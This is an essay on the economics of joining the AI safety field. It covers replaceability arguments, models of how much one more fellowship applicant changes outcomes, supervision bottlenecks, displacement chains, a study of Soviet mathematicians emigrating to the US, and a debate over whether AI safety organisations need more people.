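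A former research fellow who moved into operations or programme management would know the field but often have little experience of running anything. That may be enough for a junior post with a good manager, but not for a head of operations, so moving a hundred fellows into this work would do little in the short term to ease the most serious shortage.

Someone who manages researchers may need to understand the research. One person who had hired many people in the field said he would generally choose a researcher with some management experience over a business-school graduate with a long management career. He said he could train the researcher to manage adequately, but couldn't teach the graduate enough of the technical material to set priorities.

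A university mathematics teacher agreed, having once tried to teach mathematics to non-technical people at another organisation, all of whom dropped out. This is only one class, but it fits the view that moving from research into management is easier than the reverse. It is much less relevant to jobs such as finance or event management, where technical knowledge matters little.

Someone who moves into one of these jobs also has to consider what happens if it ends. A researcher who becomes a grantmaker may lose touch with technical work, and 80,000 Hours warns that grantmaking experience may count for little outside AI safety. An information security specialist who joins the field takes less risk, since other industries need the same skills.

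## What one more entrant adds

Suppose someone persuades an able friend to apply for AI safety jobs, and the friend gets one. The field may have gained a researcher it would otherwise have lacked, or swapped one good researcher for a slightly better one. Which happened depends on what was limiting the employer's hiring.

### The replaceability argument

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, someone else would take it and might save nine. Taking the job would then save only one more life a week. MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, used this as one argument for taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income, since whoever took that job in her place would probably give little away.

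The example assumes the charity would certainly fill the post and leaves out what the replacement would otherwise have done. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that the real effects can be considerably more complex. When he estimates the difference a typical graduate makes, he assumes that half the benefit, rather than nine-tenths, would happen anyway.

80,000 Hours later apologised for having sometimes presented the replaceability argument too simply, and worried that it had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that an employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, that the first choice may be much better than the second, and that the person who misses out can do useful work elsewhere.

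One can also ask how many extra jobs exist, on average, because one more person is available. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) puts the answer close to zero where something fixes the number of places, as with medical training in Britain. In an ordinary labour market, the newcomer slightly lowers pay, so employers hire a few more people and some other workers go elsewhere. If a 1% fall in pay makes employers want d% more workers and makes s% of workers leave, then:

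extra jobs per newcomer = d / (d + s)

Each newcomer adds half a job if employers and workers respond equally, and a quarter of a job if workers respond three times as strongly as employers. Where employers use a hiring bar ("threshold hiring"), a newcomer who is good enough adds close to one job. 80,000 Hours expected such bars mainly in very specialised or senior posts, and rarely at entry level.

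AI safety seems to divide similarly, though funders probably matter more than pay. One more applicant won't noticeably lower METR's salaries, but an outstanding one might persuade a funder to support a new project.

### 220 more applicants for 120 places

Suppose a fellowship has 120 places and 2,200 applicants, about the size of MATS in summer 2026. If ability follows a bell curve and the programme picks the best 120 without error, its fellows will average 2.03 standard deviations above the average applicant. If publicity then brings in another 220 applicants of the same quality, the fellows' average rises by 0.04, to 2.07.

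About 11 of the newcomers get places, displacing the 11 weakest of the original fellows. Those displaced were about 1.63 standard deviations above average, while the successful newcomers average 2.07, so each swap gains about 0.44 standard deviations. The total gain is small when spread over 120 fellows.

Real selection is less accurate. MATS's data on mentors' ratings support a correlation of at most about 0.5 between the programme's ranking and ability. With a correlation of 0.5, the improvement is only 0.02.

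To compare this with the time applicants spend, suppose one standard deviation of ability is worth 40% of a typical fellow's output, which is a guess. The 120 fellows work 57,600 hours in total at 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, so an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations is worth about 460 hours of a fellow's work. The newcomers would spend 440 hours on the first form at two hours each, or 880 hours at the four hours that yeedrag took. Later stages would add little time, because mentors can review only so many finalists, and a newcomer who becomes one replaces someone who would otherwise have taken the work test.

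On these assumptions, the extra applications take roughly as much time as they save, or more. The result would be better if stronger fellows did better research for years afterwards.

A newcomer stands to gain much more from applying than the field does. The 11 who succeed each get a fellowship that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

The bell curve may also understate how much the best people matter. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) compares it with a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times as productive as the rest. As more people apply, the gap between the best and second-best applicants settles at around 0.3 standard deviations with a bell curve, but keeps growing with a sufficiently unequal log-normal distribution, which makes the top candidate harder to replace.

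In the fellowship example, suppose each standard deviation of ability makes someone 2.7 times as productive. The extra 220 applicants would then raise the fellows' average output by about 4% with perfect selection, or 2% with a correlation of 0.5. The 2% would be worth about 1,150 hours, more than the time spent on the applications.

80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution is closer to the truth. Some evidence suggested that output follows a bell curve even in complex jobs such as medicine. Applicants may also differ less from one another than people in the general population do, because people who would be terrible at a job rarely apply and overqualified people look for more senior jobs.

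How replaceable a hire is also depends on the number of places. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that it had many similar candidates and found it hard to choose between them, but it was hiring ten people at once. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Someone who gets the last of 120 places is therefore probably very replaceable, even if the best applicant for a single research post is not.

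The quality of the extra applicants may matter more than their number. With the bell curve and perfect selection, if the 220 newcomers averaged one standard deviation below the existing applicants, only about one would get in. Forty newcomers averaging one standard deviation above the existing applicants would get about ten places.

### When there are empty places

Suppose instead that the fellowship has places to spare and admits every applicant who clears a hiring bar, as one in 20 does. Another 220 applicants would then add 11 fellows and displace nobody. Those 11 would work 5,280 hours in 12 weeks, more than ten times the improvement in the tournament, which was worth 460 hours. The acceptance rate is about 5% in both cases.

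The gain to the world is smaller than this gain to the field, because the 11 would otherwise have done something else, perhaps equally useful.

Where a shortage of supervision limits hiring, an extra junior who gets hired takes a place someone else would have had, but an extra senior also makes room for more juniors. If each senior can supervise four juniors, one more senior adds five people to the field, because the organisation can fill the four junior places with people it would otherwise have rejected.

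Juniors can become seniors, but an organisation trains only as many juniors as it has room for, however many apply. More applicants help if they let it choose people who are more likely to become seniors. In the earlier model, if better candidates raised the share of juniors who become seniors from a third to 40%, the number of seniors would grow by 22% a year instead of 19%. Someone who learns to lead research elsewhere, such as in a PhD or at a technology company, adds to the number of seniors without taking one of these junior places.

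### What displaced people do next

A displaced applicant may still get another job in the field. Suppose a newcomer who would produce ten units of useful research takes a post from someone who would have produced nine. That person goes to another organisation and displaces someone who would have produced seven, who then displaces someone who would have produced five. The last person leaves the field.

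The first employer gains only one unit, but the field gains five, the difference between the newcomer and the person who left. If the second person had instead filled a post that would have stayed empty, nobody would have left and the field would have gained all ten units. Counting only the first swap, as in Sophie's case, can greatly understate what a newcomer adds.

However, the people in this chain may not share the newcomer's aims. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a job that a similar candidate would have filled may mostly be helping whatever cause the displaced candidate turns to next. Someone displaced from an AI safety job might join another safety organisation, but might instead work on making AI systems more capable, which the newcomer could consider harmful.

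Some displaced people create jobs. The founder of Apollo Research wrote *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* after reaching the final stages of several searches in 2022 without getting an offer. He thought each employer had chosen a slightly better match, but if one had hired him instead, Apollo might not exist. But this is one success, and most rejected applicants probably couldn't get the money to start an organisation.

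Universities offer better evidence about what happens when many able people enter a market with few new posts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not. The Cold War had separated the two countries' mathematicians for decades, so they had specialised in different subjects without expecting to compete.

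Americans in the overlapping subjects published less than would be expected from their earlier records and became less likely to write very influential papers. The weaker ones were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the lost American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

The newcomers brought new ideas, and an American mathematician at Harvard called the early visits "fantastic" in 1990. The newcomers' students also did better over their careers than other students at the same universities. But students whose American advisers faced Soviet competition did worse, and their losses outweighed those gains.

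This is roughly what one would expect in a tournament, although mathematicians competed for journal space as well as posts. Publications are an imperfect measure of progress, because a few new ideas can matter more than many ordinary papers. Displacement should be weaker in AI safety than among mathematicians, because funders can pay for new organisations.

### Does the field need more people?

The latest calls to join the field are very direct. On 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published a post with the subtitle "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". The case for recruiting more people has four premises:

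1. The field has useful work that nobody is doing.
2. More people would get that work done.
3. Recruitment brings in people who can do it.
4. The extra work is worth more than what the recruits and other applicants give up.

Few people in this dispute deny the first premise. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and the sceptics mostly accept that the problems are important.

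They disagree about the second. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026) asked why top candidates still struggle to get jobs if more people are needed. Its author had the impression that new jobs on the 80,000 Hours board attracted hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. He took this as a sign that employers already had the people they needed, and asked why organisations with plenty of money weren't creating more jobs.

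Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied that impressive applicants often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires. He also said that even when a problem needs more people, organisations may not have the management capacity to absorb them.

The author answered that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally pick whoever can deliver fastest with the least supervision. He said that technology companies, by contrast, hired quickly during the pandemic and trained people who weren't perfect matches. He asked why more money wasn't going into middle managers and training if management was the problem.

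Barnes's explanation is plausible, but it implies that more applicants alone won't get the work done. The author's evidence doesn't rule out a shortage, though, because hundreds of applicants with good CVs may include very few who can do a particular job. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* suggests that even people with the right skills may not understand AI safety, or may fail to show that they do. The pandemic is also a mixed precedent, since many technology companies that hired so quickly laid people off soon afterwards.

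The third premise depends on whom recruiters reach. A general appeal may bring in mostly students and career-changers, but Coefficient Giving says it especially wants experienced people for its own team, who can set strategy and build new programmes. 80,000 Hours has often found that the best candidates need strong encouragement because they are busy or underestimate themselves. That is a reason to approach such people individually.

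Much of the disagreement disappears once each side says which people it means:

| Person who joins | What one more is likely to add |
|---|---|
| Junior researcher who needs supervision | A small improvement on whoever they displace, in the short term |
| Researcher who can work independently | A whole extra researcher, unless a headcount rule limits hiring |
| Researcher who can supervise | Their own work and several junior places |
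| Founder with a good plan | A new organisation, though it may take staff from existing ones |
| Experienced generalist who knows the field | A filled post, if the employer would otherwise have left it empty |

Promising projects can therefore lack people, as Coefficient Giving says, while hundreds of capable juniors can't find jobs. Barnes's point about management explains how both can be true. We don't yet know whether employers could train more of those juniors if funders paid for more managers. An organisation could test this by hiring an extra research manager and seeing how many more juniors it could take on without its research getting worse.

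The fourth premise is about the burden on applicants, which is hardest to justify when recruiters don't tell people their chances. A commenter on the same post compared the field to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The commenter argued that the restaurant could keep advertising but should say how many portions it has.

80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* warns that even strong candidates might struggle. It also says that the 80,000 Hours job board lists over 3,000 new jobs a year, but that figure includes jobs in causes other than AI safety.

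Another commenter, who had small children, a demanding job and no degree from a top college, asked whether to apply, and saw no point if organisations could fill their posts with committed graduates of elite universities. That may well be right for a junior research post. If the commenter has years of experience managing people, the chances could be much better, and the commenter would be less likely to displace someone just as good.
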